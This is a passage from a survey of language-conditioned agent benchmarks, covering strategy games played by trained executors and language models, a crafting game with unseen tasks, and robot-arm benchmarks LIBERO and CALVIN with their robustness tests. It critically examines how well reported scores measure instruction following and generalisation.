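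Jacob and colleagues tested obedience most directly in a measure separate from winning. They gave each executor random orders to build a particular unit and recorded the kind of each unit it produced. The probabilities of building a wrong unit, summed across the kinds ordered, came to 2.98 for the executor with one set of rules and 1.98 for the one with three. If this covers all seven kinds of unit, including peasants, the executors built the wrong one about 43% and 28% of the time on average. Some of these errors may predate the reinforcement learning, but Jacob and colleagues give no total for the original executor to compare.

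"Swordman" was among the words that changed most. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordmen has a higher win rate, even though it has not followed the instruction.

### Language models as players

Recent strategy-game benchmarks test general-purpose language models, which were probably pretrained on a good deal of text about such games. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a text version of the commercial game StarCraft II. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source game with much larger armies. *TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler game for models that receive only text.

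| Benchmark | Training on the game | What varies | Leading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC2Arena | None, or fine-tuning on recorded wins | Opponent, and which of three races the model plays | DeepSeek-V3 wins 73% against the level-6 built-in opponent, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 72% |
| RTSGameBench | None | Number of players, opponent's level, and goal in the mini-games | Gemini 3.7 Flash wins 100% of the easiest duels and 30% of the hardest |
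| TextCraft | None, though some models receive written advice | Opponent and map | GPT-6 Astra wins 96 of 100 games |

The SC2Arena agent divides the work in the same way as MiniRTS. A planner writes a command such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor translates it into the format that the game accepts. A verifier checks the output of both and prompts them to correct mistakes. Without the planner's commands, the prompted Qwen model's win rate against level-7 opponents fell from 55% to 40%.

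Shen and colleagues also report that fine-tuning raised the valid action ratio from 48% to 86% at level 6. This ratio measures whether the game can execute an action, not whether the action follows the planner's instruction. The executor's verifier checks the format, the parameters and whether the player has enough resources. An executor that trains a soldier when the instruction was to build a barracks would pass all three checks. They also favoured success over obedience when choosing training examples, keeping the actions after which the army and the economy grew most over the next 30 seconds.

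In RTSGameBench, the model sees screenshots and a text summary, and gives orders to groups of units. The game pauses while the model computes its next orders, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.7 Flash does well in duels against the weakest opponents, but with two allies against four enemies, it wins only 17% of games at the easiest level and none at the harder ones. People using the same interface won at least 70% of their games in every type of match, though they played only ten games per setting.

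The software around the model has a large effect here too. The same Gemini model won 17%, 43% and 80% of the easiest duels with three earlier agent designs, and 100% with the design that Kim and colleagues propose.

The five mini-games in RTSGameBench are closer to instruction following, because each has its own goal and the model has to read what counts as success. In one, it must reach production targets within a time limit, and in another it must defend several buildings against attacks from different directions. At the hardest level, Gemini 3.7 Flash won between 13% and 37% of its runs, depending on the mini-game, and people won 60% to 70%. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of the models trained on the game, so every goal is unseen. But there are no trained tasks for comparison, so a failure could come from the new goal or from general weakness at the game. Kim and colleagues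 tested their agent without images but did not test it without the description of the goal.

They also built a system that turns a user's written request into a new mini-game. These games could supply goals that no model has practised, although the request goes to the agents that design the game, not to the player.

### Following advice and still losing

Like MiniRTS, TextCraft has a 32 by 32 grid, hidden areas and units that counter one another. Eighteen models played 100 games each. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 82 wins, Claude Opus 5 with 76 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with 66, while Claude Haiku 4.5 won only 4. Kim and colleagues tested none of the top three, so their results may understate what the best current models can do.

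Misreading the state of the game doesn't explain the differences between the models. Artiles and colleagues gave nine of them, including the best and the worst, 200 questions about it, and all nine answered at least 96% correctly.

Artiles and colleagues then gave weak models a handbook of up to eight pieces of advice. A stronger model wrote it after reading the weak model's practice games, all against four scripted bots on a single map. Haiku's handbooks contained a definite plan, with six to eight workers, an early barracks and an army built around marauders, a long-range unit. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Claude Sonnet 5, but with its final handbook it won 11 of 20. With a handbook based only on the rules, it won none. That handbook covered every aspect of the game, but Haiku had to judge when each piece of advice applied.

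There is also evidence that Haiku followed the plan. Without a handbook, most of its games had many failed orders and a late army. With one, its games against Sonnet resembled other games that began with an early marauder attack. Following the same advice, it opened the same way against Opus 5, but Opus defeated the attack and Haiku had no further plan. Its win rate fell from 55% against Sonnet to zero against Opus.

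The win rate of a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, depended heavily on the advice in its handbook. After practice against a bot that builds only soldiers, it won 79% of games against a panel of eight language models on five maps, four of them new. After practice against a bot that builds only marauders, it won 29%, because its handbook recommended a unit that rarely counters what language models build. The opponents and most of the maps were new in these tests, but the goal was still to destroy the enemy's command centres.

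The best evidence that words change what the models do comes from games between teams of two. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 played against an identical team that couldn't chat, and won only 6 of 24 games. On one map the chatting team lost all eight games, each time after agreeing to save up for another command centre while its army fell behind. Artiles and colleagues replayed three of these games from the same starting conditions and edited the replies so that the teammate objected to the plan. With 16 messages edited, the chatting team won all three. Early in the replays it was also producing as large an army as its opponents, instead of one about 40% smaller. Three games are a small sample, and a teammate's suggestion isn't quite an order, but the experiment changes only the language, which few of the other strategy-game experiments do.

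### Spoken orders during play

In *Adaptive Command*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) returned to human orders and scored obedience separately from winning. Players talk to a language model during a game of StarCraft II. If a player says "I want to play a sky army style", for example, the model suggests suitable flying units. If the player agrees, the model adjusts a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that controls the army. Players can also use the keyboard and mouse as usual. The models had no extra training on the game.

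Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it, all against the level-6 built-in opponent. The last column is a rating from 1 to 5 of how accurately the system carried out their instructions:

| Players | Wins without the system (%) | Wins with it (%) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 42 | 4.1 |
| Intermediate | 58 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |

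The experts won every game, even though the system they used often failed to do what they wanted. They could beat this opponent without help, so their win rate doesn't measure how well the system worked. Ma and colleagues suspect that expert instructions were too sophisticated for the system. The ratings are rough, and the paper attributes them to the research team in one place and to the players in another.

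Each win rate covers only 12 games, so the intermediate players' improvement is just two extra wins. The novices' five wins are more striking, but the behaviour tree can play a basic strategy by itself. Ma and colleagues didn't test it without a human giving orders, so it might have won some or all of those five games without instructions.

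## A crafting game with 35 tasks never rewarded in training

In the strategy games above, trained agents always play to win. In the crafting game in *Ask Your Humans*, the agent must make a particular item in each episode, such as a wooden door or a diamond pickaxe. Chen and colleagues tested their agent on 35 items that it had never had to make in training.

### The game and its data

The game takes place on a 5-by-5 grid that the agent can see in full. The grid holds tools, raw materials, crafting benches and obstacles, which the game shuffles for every episode. The agent has eight actions: four moves, plus grab, mine, craft and toggle. To make brick stairs, for example, it picks up a pickaxe, mines some brick and crafts the stairs at a bench. A door may block its way until it finds a key or flips a switch. The agent has 100 actions to finish the task.

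Chen and colleagues count one step for every item the agent must mine or craft. Iron ore takes one step and brick stairs take two. A diamond pickaxe takes five, because the agent also needs wood, a plank, a stick and a diamond.

The training data cover 14 crafts. Crowd workers saw the goal, the recipes and the board, typed an instruction, carried it out and then typed the next one. Anyone who wrote instructions as detailed as "press left" had to redo the level. The 5,601 games contain 35,901 instructions, or about six per game. The workers wrote in natural language but used a narrow vocabulary. Only 212 words occurred at least five times after spell-checking, compared with about 1,200 in Room-to-Room.

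### An agent that writes its own instructions

At test time the agent receives only the name of the item as its goal. One network takes the board, the inventory and the goal as input and generates an instruction such as "go to pickaxe and press grab". A second network then picks an action using the same inputs and the first network's internal representation of that instruction. The agent repeats this at every time step and keeps the same instruction for about five steps on average.

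The agent first learns by imitation to reproduce the workers' sentences and actions. It then practises the 14 crafts with reinforcement learning and gets a reward only for a finished item. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues freeze the network that writes instructions because they found that rewards distorted its language, much as rewards changed the meaning of orders in MiniRTS.

The test therefore measures whether an agent can break a new goal into stages it already knows. Nobody tells the agent to fetch the axe, so the test doesn't measure whether it would obey such an order.

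### What is new about a cobblestone ingot

Chen and colleagues give "Cobblestone Ingot" as an example of an unseen task. The agent has practised fetching a pickaxe and mining cobblestone in "Cobblestone Stairs", and crafting an ingot in "Iron Ingot". It has never received a reward or a demonstration for making an ingot from cobblestone. The test is a systematic split in which the agent must combine familiar materials and products in new ways.

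The way the agent represents goals makes this recombination easier. Each word has a vector learned from ordinary text, and a name of several words is the sum of its vectors:

$$e(\text{cobblestone ingot}) = e(\text{cobblestone}) + e(\text{ingot}).$$

Both terms are familiar from training, even though the sum is new.

An ingot, however, takes three steps, one more than cobblestone stairs. The extra item is probably coal, since one worker's instruction was to mine "both the iron ore vein and the coal vein". The goal's name doesn't mention coal, so the agent has to apply what it learned about iron ingots. It succeeded at this task, the paper's own example, in only 2 of 100 games, one of the worst results in the test.

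### Results on the 35 crafts

The table shows average success rates (%) over 100 games per craft. The two rows for three-step crafts are averages of the paper's individual results.

| Unseen crafts | Number | Reinforcement learning alone | Imitation and rewards, no language | Imitation and rewards, with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 18 | 46 | 81 | 98 |
| Three steps, ingots | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
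| Three steps, other items | 6 | 0 | 77 | 87 |
| Five steps | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 35 | 23 | 55 | 69 |

The language agent's 69% depends heavily on the choice of crafts, since more than half of them take only two steps. If each craft length counted equally, the agent would score about 52%.

The agent's success rate on three-step crafts averaged 49%, but almost none of the individual crafts had a rate near that. It made wooden boots, leggings, chestplates and helmets and leather stairs at least 95% of the time, but a leather door only 39% of the time. Ingots ranged from 0% (brick and wood) to 40% (diamond). The agent had trained on only one kind of ingot, but that can't fully explain the low rates, because it had also trained on only one kind of door and made the two-step doors almost every time. An unnamed ingredient, possibly coal, seems a likelier cause. In a published example where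 the agent successfully made a diamond ingot, its instructions mention the pickaxe, the diamond ore and the workbench but not coal. If the recipe does need coal, the agent fetched it without writing that down.

The five-step crafts are all pickaxes. After training on stone and diamond pickaxes, the agent made a brick one in 36% of games and a gold one in 14%, but it never made a leather, wooden or iron one. No other agent made any of these five untrained pickaxes.

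Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's lead to language. To support this, they trained two other agents, one to reconstruct the game's state instead of writing instructions and the other to predict the next state. Both matched the language agent on the trained crafts but averaged 30% and 22% on the unseen ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both did worse than an agent trained without any of these extra tasks (55%). The language agent also had information that the others lacked, since the workers' sentences mark where one stage ends and the next begins. A fairer control would replace each sentence with an arbitrary code for the same stage. HAL and MiniRTS both used such a control, and in both the codes did worse than words.

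The agent's sentences don't fully determine what it does either. While making a leather door, it wrote that it should go to the "leather boots bench", but it still made the door. The network that picks actions also receives the goal as input, so it can pick the right action even when a sentence contains a wrong word.

### Unseen crafts that demand little

An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations or language, scored 90% or more on seven of the 18 two-step crafts, including 95% on stone boots. Chen and colleagues describe it as essentially wandering around the grid and interacting with whatever it finds. This is often enough on a board of 25 cells, since people needed only about 21 actions for a two-step craft and the agent has 100. Although these seven crafts are unseen tasks, they hardly require an agent to do anything new. The paper doesn't include a run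 with the goal hidden, which would show how many of the 35 tasks an agent can complete this way.

Without the seven crafts, the average falls to 61% for the language agent and 46% for the agent without language, so the lead doesn't depend on them. But three doors (cobblestone, brick and diamond) account for about 70% of the lead on two-step crafts. The language agent made them in 97–99% of games, and the other agent in 18–37%.

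The list also probably repeats some tasks under different names. In a published example, the agent makes stone boots from cobblestone, which suggests that stone boots and cobblestone boots are the same task. Six pairs on the list follow this stone/cobblestone pattern.

With 100 games per craft, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Differences between training runs could be much larger. Chen and colleagues don't report them for the 35 crafts, but in their few-shot experiment the standard deviation between runs reached 40 points for one agent.

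### Adding demonstrations or rewards

In that experiment, Chen and colleagues chose three of the 14 training crafts, with one, two and three steps, and withheld the reward for them. The agent still received demonstrations. They repeated this with three different choices. The table has the average success rates (%) on the withheld crafts:

| Craft | No language: 20 demonstrations | 40 | All | With language: 20 demonstrations | 40 | All |
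|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 96 | 91 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 95 |
| Two steps | 66 | 64 | 66 | 87 | 73 | 82 |
| Three steps | 1 | 23 | 22 | 5 | 47 | 74 |

"All" means 300 to 500 demonstrations per craft. Language made no difference on one-step crafts but a large difference on three-step crafts, at least with 40 or more demonstrations. Oddly, the language agent did worse on two-step crafts here, with demonstrations, than on the 18 unseen two-step crafts without demonstrations (98%). Only three training crafts take two steps, so withholding one leaves only two rewarded crafts of that length. Good results on unseen tasks may therefore depend on enough similar tasks in training.

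In the reverse experiment, the agent received rewards for some of the unseen crafts but no demonstrations. After this practice, the language agent made five-step items 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone still scored 0% on them. The agent trained by imitation and rewards without language scored 0% even on two-step crafts, which Chen and colleagues attributed to overfitting. That is hard to reconcile with the 81% that the same design averaged on two-step crafts with no practice.

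According to a correction in the paper, a bug made the agents trained only by imitation look worse than they were. The table gives the language version 9% on two-step and 4% on three-step trained crafts, but Chen and colleagues now expect about 15% and 5%. On one-step crafts, they expect about 40% instead of the 18–19% average given in the text. They say the bug doesn't affect their conclusions, which seems right, since the main comparisons are between agents that also trained with rewards. But the few-shot table has similarly low scores for imitation alone, and the correction doesn't mention them.

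### Policy sketches and analogies

The crafting game extends one from *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016). A policy sketch is a short list of named stages. The sketch for making a bed is "get wood, use toolshed, get grass, use workbench". The agent isn't told what the names mean. It has a small network for each name and runs the networks in the order of the sketch, moving to the next when the current one signals that it has finished. Since "get wood" appears in many sketches, rewards from many tasks train the same network.

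Andreas and colleagues trained an agent on eight crafting tasks and held out two, making a bed and making an axe. Given the sketches for these two, the agent succeeded 77% of the time without further training, compared with 89% when it had trained on all ten. For a single network that received the whole sketch as input, success fell from 49% with all ten tasks in training to 1% with two held out. The result is good evidence for using separate, reusable parts, but the axe task was hardly new. Any agent that learned to get gems in training had already made axes, because the sketch for getting a gem consists of the four stages for making an axe followed by "use axe".

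Chen and colleagues point out that this agent needs somebody to supply the sketch for each new task, whereas theirs writes its own.

Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also gave their agent the stages, as a list of template instructions such as "Pick up 2 pig". It acted in a 3D world based on Minecraft and learned from pixels. To help it with new pairs of verb and object, they added an analogy constraint to training. If $\varphi$ is the network's internal representation of a task, the constraint is

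$$\varphi(\text{visit}, X) - \varphi(\text{visit}, Y) \approx \varphi(\text{pick up}, X) - \varphi(\text{pick up}, Y).$$

Swapping one object for another then has the same effect whatever the verb, so an agent that can visit X and Y and pick up X should be able to pick up Y. Further constraints stop the network from meeting this condition by representing every task the same way.

With the analogy constraint, success on unseen pairs rose from 34.8% to 99.5%. In a harder test, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others, and the agent never trained on this verb with some of those kinds. Success rose from 2.2% to 99.7%. In this test, the agent didn't have to work out which group a new object belonged to, because Oh and colleagues built the grouping into the constraint by drawing analogies only between objects of the same group.

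After training on lists of 4 instructions, the agent completed 75% of longer lists with 20 familiar instructions and 56% of 20-instruction lists that included unseen ones. Even 56% requires high accuracy on each instruction, since an agent that gets each one right 97% of the time would complete only about that share.

### Held-out goals in later crafting games

*Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (2023) reuses the world from *Ask Your Humans*, with 26 composite tasks for training and 12 new ones for testing. The new tasks combine the same basic tasks in different ways.

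The closest recent counterpart is *CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025), which uses a larger, changing world with creatures that move by themselves. It has 3,924 instructions for 496 goals, 203 of which are for testing. GPT-4 wrote the instructions, so they are more varied than templates. The paper gives the vocabulary as 3,423 words in one place and 2,923 in another. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agent, a CrafText agent has to follow a full sentence, such as "Place a stone one block to the left of the furnace."

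CrafText has separate tests for new wording and new goals. In the second, an agent that has placed a stone beside a furnace may have to place a furnace four blocks above a stone. The table has the success rates (%) on tasks of medium difficulty:

| Agent | Trained goals | Same goals, reworded | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T, with a pretrained text encoder | 40 | 36 | 22 |
| PPO-T+, with a plan written by GPT-4 | 45 | 35 | 28 |
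| FiLM | 43 | 35 | 26 |
| Dynalang, which predicts what it will see and read | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Rewording alone accounts for 10 of the 17 points that PPO-T+ loses on new goals, but only 4 of the 18 that PPO-T loses. A benchmark with a single test score would hide this difference. On building tasks, all four agents have exactly the same scores for reworded goals as for new ones, which could be a copying error. Volovikova and colleagues gave small rewards for discovering basic achievements, so the agents had some supervision on parts of the new goals.

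Other recent work tests agents on longer recipes than those used in training. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built TextCraft-Synth, a text game with invented items, unrelated to the strategy game TextCraft. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on items whose crafting trees had 4 to 6 levels, then tested it on items with 7 to 9. The ordinary agent's success rate fell from 87% to 20%. The success rate of a recursive agent, which can hand part of the work to a new copy of itself, fell only from 98% to 88%.

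Recursion helps because it turns an unseen task into familiar ones. The ingredients of a depth-9 item have a depth of at most 8, and after a few rounds of delegation each copy of the agent has to make an item of a depth it practised in training. The agent still has to plan, but it can look up recipes instead of guessing them. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) similarly trains on recipes of depths 2 to 4 and tests on deeper ones, with the same items and crafting rules in both.

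In *WordCraft* (Jiang, Luketina and colleagues, 2020), the agent must know or guess which items combine, and common sense is meant to help. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) splits this game into 4,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks that share no goal items. Every test task is therefore unseen, although each needs at most two combinations.

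GemForge, a game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), makes agents discover its recipes by playing. The score covers the first five episodes. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.4 over all five, compared with 59.4 for the best human player. In its best episode, Claude reached 93.9 on average, while that player reached 99.9 in theirs. The best-episode score isn't a zero-shot result, since the agent can learn from earlier attempts. It also depends on the software around the model. Kimi K3 scored 81.8 with one agent design and 53.0 with another.

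## LIBERO and CALVIN, robot arms tested mostly on trained tasks

A model controlling a robot arm must output several numbers many times a second to set how the hand moves and turns and whether the gripper closes, whereas an agent in a crafting game chooses among a few fixed actions. Most models that control robot arms from camera images and an instruction are now vision-language-action models (VLAs). Researchers compare VLAs most often on two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN.

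*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the design of OpenVLA, a simple example of a VLA from 2024. OpenVLA starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that was pretrained on images and text and outputs tokens, the fragments that make up written text. Its developers divided the range of each component of the arm's movement into 256 steps and assigned each step one of the 256 least used tokens, so the model outputs movements much as it outputs text. They trained it on more than 970,000 recorded robot episodes before fine-tuning it for particular benchmarks.

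Many newer VLAs output the numbers directly and predict a series of actions from each image. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) lists default settings from 7 to 50 for the number of actions the arm carries out before the model receives a new image. At LIBERO's rate of 20 actions per second, 50 actions take two and a half seconds.

### LIBERO and its standard test

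Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, released 130 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects:

| Suite | Tasks | What differs between its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | Which of two identical bowls to put on a plate |
| Object | 10 | Which item to pick up and put down |
| Goal | 10 | What to do with the objects in one fixed scene |
| Long | 10 | Scenes, objects and goals, with several steps per task |
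| LIBERO-90 | 90 | Scenes, objects and goals, in shorter tasks |

A program wrote LIBERO's instructions by filling in templates that Liu and colleagues had extracted from people's descriptions of everyday activities. The wording varies little. The Object suite instructions given in *TGRPO* (2025) differ only in the name of the item, as in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Human operators steered the arm through 50 demonstrations of each task, for a total of 6,500, including 2,000 for the four suites of ten tasks each.

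Researchers usually fine-tune a model on the demonstrations for one suite, or for all four small suites together. They then test it on the same tasks, running each from 50 fixed starting states, for a total of 500 episodes per suite. Some instead train on LIBERO-90 and test on the other suites, so the model is tested on tasks it wasn't trained on.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's standard test uses the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as training, and only slightly varies the objects' starting positions. Ide and colleagues found that in 6 of the 10 Object tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states, and in the other 4 it moves by at most 1.9 cm. These positions are also within 5 mm of where the target stood in the training demonstrations. BabyAI's original test had no held-out tasks either, but it rearranged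 the room for every episode.

### CALVIN's fourth environment

The second benchmark, *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), changes more. The arm works at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a button, a light switch and three coloured blocks. The desk has four versions, A, B, C and D, with different textures and with the door, drawer, button and switch in different places. The arm can do 34 tasks at each desk, such as opening the drawer or lifting the red block. A program checks the result. For example, the drawer must move at least 10 cm to count as open.

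CALVIN's training data come from three untrained people who played with the arm through a virtual-reality headset for about six hours at each desk. They were told only to explore without dropping anything off the table. A program then found stretches of the recording in which they happened to complete one of the 34 tasks and paired them with instructions. Crowd workers had written over 400 of these instructions in their own words, such as "go slide the blue block to the left". Only 1% of the recorded data has instructions.

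In the hardest of CALVIN's three splits, ABC-to-D, the agent trains at the first three desks and is tested at the fourth. The test consists of 1,000 chains of five tasks, for example turning on a light, opening the drawer, pushing a block, picking it up and placing it behind the sliding door. The agent gets the next instruction only if it completes the current task. The test instructions also use new wording.

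ABC-to-D tests trained tasks in an unseen environment, much as Room-to-Room tests agents in new buildings. The environment changes less than in Room-to-Room, because the desk, arm and main camera stay in the same position and every part of the scene appeared somewhere in training. The five tasks may come in a new order, but the agent doesn't have to plan or remember it. CALVIN does require the agent to use language, since many tasks are possible at the same desk and the arm starts each chain from a neutral position that doesn't reveal the first task.

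### Scores in 2026

The usual score on CALVIN is the average number of tasks completed per chain, which is the sum of the success rates for completing at least one, two, three, four and five tasks:

$$\bar{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} P(\text{at least } k \text{ tasks completed}).$$

The best of Mees and colleagues' baselines on ABC-to-D completed the first task in 30.4% of chains and the first two in 1.3%, or about 0.3 tasks per chain. *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026) reports 4.53 tasks per chain for its own method and 4.28 for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, so the new desk now poses little difficulty. OpenVLA-OFT finished all five tasks in 72.9% of chains. Its success rate on each task it reached was between 91% and 97%, so much of the remaining loss comes from small chances of failure that add up over a chain.

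On LIBERO, Feng and colleagues report 99.2% on Spatial, 99.6% on Object, 98.6% on Goal and 96.2% on Long, averaging 98.4%. OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1%, and the best published average is 98.6%, according to *ΔWAM* (2026). With 2,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so LIBERO scores are hardly useful for ranking the leading models any more.

### LIBERO-PRO and memorised positions

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to measure how well these models perform when the test differs from training. They change the objects' colour, texture, size or position, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, or the task itself. Only a change of task, such as a different target object or action, can produce an unseen task.

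New colours and new wording lowered success rates only slightly because, according to *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), these changes don't require new movements. Results with changed surroundings varied between models. New positions and new tasks were far harder, as the success rates (%) in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) show. The first two models average about 94% and 97% on standard LIBERO.

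| Change | Suite | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA | Video Prediction Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions swapped | Spatial | 0 | 20 | 0 | 54 |
| | Object | 2 | 17 | 2 | 58 |
| | Goal | 0 | 38 | 1 | 37 |
| | Long | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Task changed | Spatial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| | Object | 0 | 1 | 8 | 47 |
| | Goal | 0 | 2 | 9 | 55 |
| | Long | 0 | 1 | 10 | 31 |

This collapse doesn't show in the overall LIBERO-PRO score, which averages results across all five changes. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) note in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA scores 52% overall even though it solves none of the tests with new positions or new tasks.

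They also found that the public leaderboard's scores for changed tasks depend on which instruction the model received. π0.5 averaged 26% rather than 1% when another group re-ran it with the instruction stored in the changed task's file. The near-zero scores for changed tasks in the table may therefore be too low, at least for π0.5.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the target, a bottle of salad dressing, with a can of alphabet soup, the model picked up the soup. When they removed the target altogether, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. They conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect memorisation of the training set.

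This is convincing for some models but too general. Ide and colleagues moved the target in the Object tasks by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the placements where a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time, as evidence that the task was still possible. With ten actions between images, X-VLA fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, whereas π0.5 fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. A model that had only memorised where to reach could not score 89.5%. LIBERO-PRO's position test is harsher than a shift of a few centimetres because it swaps pairs of objects, which puts the wrong object in the familiar place. Still, models with similar LIBERO scores can differ widely in how much they rely on memory.

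Further fine-tuning can make a good model worse at handling new placements. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on more demonstrations of single tasks. On one of these tasks, its success rate at the new placements fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, while its standard score stayed at 100%.

### LIBERO-Plus and seven kinds of change

LIBERO-Plus is a larger set of stress tests, with 10,030 variants of the 40 tasks in the four small suites. The variants change the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the noise in the images or the layout of objects. The goal stays the same, so LIBERO-Plus has no unseen tasks. Fei and colleagues dropped variants that all or nearly all of their baseline models solved, so the test is harder than a random sample of such variants would be.

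The table gives success rates (%). The last column is for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues fine-tuned on about 20,000 extra episodes with similar variations.

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 92.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 3.5 | 6.0 | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 58.8 | 79.5 | 85.8 |
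| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 88.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 34.8 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| All | 15.6 | 53.6 | 69.6 | 79.6 |

The extra training helped most with camera changes, where the training angles were only 5 degrees from the test angles. It didn't help with changes to the arm's starting pose, which the extra data did not vary. The improvement seems to come more from training on conditions close to those in the test than from a general gain in robustness.

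LIBERO-Plus also has a flaw that badly affects a few models. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of its instructions, by their count every variant outside the wording category, end in stray settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". A test of lighting or camera angle therefore also tests how a model reacts to meaningless text. Removing the text raised one small model, SmolVLA-LP, from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object variants, but eight of the ten models tested changed by at most 8.2 points on any suite.

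### Altered, missing and translated instructions

Liu and colleagues, who created LIBERO, found early on that their agents learned the Long tasks just as well when they replaced each instruction with a label such as "Task 5". The content of the instructions hardly mattered because the agents only had to tell ten trained tasks apart, and a label is enough for that.

VLAs can often complete a task without even a label for it. When Zhou and colleagues typed "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of the request for salad dressing, the arm made nearly the same movements and picked up the salad dressing. Fang and colleagues found that with the instruction removed, OpenVLA-OFT still averages 69.1% success over the four suites and π0.5 averages 51.7%. As the first section described, these successes come mainly from suites where the robot can infer the task from the scene.

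Fei and colleagues also kept a scene from the Object suite but asked for another item in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually fetched the original item. Fetching tomato sauce is one of the suite's ten tasks, so a model trained on the whole suite had been trained on the same instruction in another scene. The failure is therefore weak evidence about unseen tasks. The model associated the scene with one task so strongly that the instruction had little effect.

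*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 episodes. The model followed a swapped instruction in Goal but ignored the instruction where the layout predicted the task.

Translation keeps the meaning and changes every word. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions by machine into nine languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic. To check the translations, they turned them back into English, and the models' predictions then agreed with those for the original sentences 98–99% of the time. The table has the success rates (%), with the lowest and highest of the nine languages:

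| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, other languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 | 97.8 | 67.8–75.4 |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 | 98.8 | 67.8–80.8 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 | 97.6 | 11.4–16.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 | 93.4 | 70.8–77.6 |
| Average | 97.1 | 50.8–65.3 | 96.9 | 55.4–61.2 |

On Goal, both models do about as well as a policy that picks one of the ten tasks at random and carries it out perfectly.

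In a comparison with Fang and colleagues' figures, OpenVLA-OFT averages 69.1% success with no instruction, which is higher than its average in any of the nine languages. Foreign text therefore disrupts movements that the model could have made from the images alone, so a drop in success after a change of wording doesn't prove that a model understood the original wording.

The same thing happens in English with SmolVLA. When Ide and colleagues added two ordinary, irrelevant words to the standard instructions, the success rate of one SmolVLA model dropped by 76 points. The model still carries out a different task when given that task's instruction, so it uses the text, but only when the wording is nearly identical to the wording used in training.

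Dong and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance in two ways. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT with Chinese instructions raised its score on Goal from 9.8% to 76.4%. Their second method needs no retraining. When the choice of action depends heavily on language, it shifts the model's internal state towards similar states recorded during English runs. This raised π0.5's average to about 80–82% in every language. But the recordings come from training episodes. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, so they have matching English recordings, which an unseen task would not have.

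### Lifelong learning and newer models

LIBERO's creators didn't design it to test unseen tasks. They wanted to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and loses access to the data from earlier ones. It makes sense to test such a robot on trained tasks, because the aim is to see what it has forgotten. If $c_{i,k}$ is the success rate on task $k$ after the robot has learned $i$ tasks out of $K$, Liu and colleagues measure the forgetting of task $k$ as

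$$\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{K}\big(c_{k,k} - c_{i,k}\big).$$

On the Object suite, an agent that was simply fine-tuned on each new task lost 0.76 on average, or most of what it had learned. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, lost 0.17.

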